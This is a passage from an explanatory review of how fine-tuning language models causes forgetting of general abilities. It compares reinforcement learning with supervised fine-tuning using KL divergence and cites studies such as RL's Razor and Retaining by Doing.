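Using few examples and few training steps also helps preserve other abilities. Harmon and colleagues used 12 public benchmarks to compare almost 30 pairs of models before and after further training. Models that already followed instructions forgot little after a small amount of reasoning training, though they also gained little on these benchmarks. Results were mixed with larger training sets. Cai and colleagues report no general benchmark, but they made only a single pass through 1,200 examples, which is small by these standards, so widespread forgetting seems unlikely.

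Adding general examples to the training data addresses the cause more directly, because the loss then penalises mistakes on those examples too. Harmon and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on one task after another caused major forgetting, and training on synthetic examples of the old tasks reduced it. Added examples probably give less protection to abilities they don't cover. In Harmon and colleagues' own experiments, merging, which combines the weights of different versions of a model, did not reliably prevent forgetting.

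Training on one subject can also change how a model behaves on others. Harmon and colleagues found that models given extensive further training on code or maths followed instructions less well. For example, a coding model asked who was the president of the US might answer and then continue with code. Putting a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem, so the models had kept at least some of the knowledge, but it had become harder to elicit. Cai and colleagues used far less data, but they taught their model a narrow output format, so it would be worth checking whether it still follows instructions to answer in other ways.

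The final model may also lack abilities it had partway through training. *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that models answered up to 25% of benchmark questions correctly at some checkpoint but incorrectly at the end of training. Some of this is probably luck, since a model with a constant 30% chance of answering a question correctly would get it right at least once in eight independent attempts 94% of the time. Even so, saving several checkpoints and testing each on general tasks is an easy precaution.

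### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, chemistry or the use of software tools, then tested it on six general benchmarks, including tests of factual knowledge, common sense, programming and instruction following. They trained dozens of models with different settings to compare the two methods at equal success on the new task. Reinforcement learning left the general scores almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially, most sharply when the new task was maths.

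Their explanation is that reinforcement learning changes the model's answers less than supervised fine-tuning does. They measure the change on the new task by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = Σ p(before) ln[p(before) / p(after)]

Suppose a model can express the right answer to a causal question as a sentence or as an arrow between two names:

| | Sentence | Arrow | Wrong answer | KL divergence |
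|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | – |
| After supervised training on arrows | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1.76 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.76 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.83 |

Both trained models are right 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning rewards either form of answer, so the model can keep its tendency to answer in sentences. Supervised training also makes the model adopt the form used in the examples.

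This divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting in the language models and 96% in a much smaller network that classified images. For the smaller network, Shenfeld and colleagues could also work out which correct labels required the least change from the original network. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend on how far the training examples are from what the model would already produce, rather than on the training method itself.

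In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models. They attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning to training on the model's own answers, not to the explicit penalty that some versions impose for moving away from the original model.

Harmon and colleagues, by contrast, found similar forgetting with both methods. But they compared published models that differed in their training data and in many other ways, while Shenfeld and colleagues used the same prompts for both methods. Shenfeld and colleagues' controlled comparison is better evidence about the methods, although it involved only one small language model.

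The CauGym maths scores show no advantage for reinforcement learning either, since supervised fine-tuning had the highest average. This may be because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the supervised solutions and the model being trained had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, so the solutions were probably close to what that model would have written itself.

Researchers can get some of the same benefit without full reinforcement learning. *Retaining by Doing* reports that training on data that only approximately match the model's current answers can reduce forgetting, and that such data take much less computation to produce. For causal training, researchers could fine-tune a model on its own correct answers, as Astorga and colleagues did in *CauSim*. Cai and colleagues could have done this with Mistral-7B, which answered most of their test questions correctly before training.
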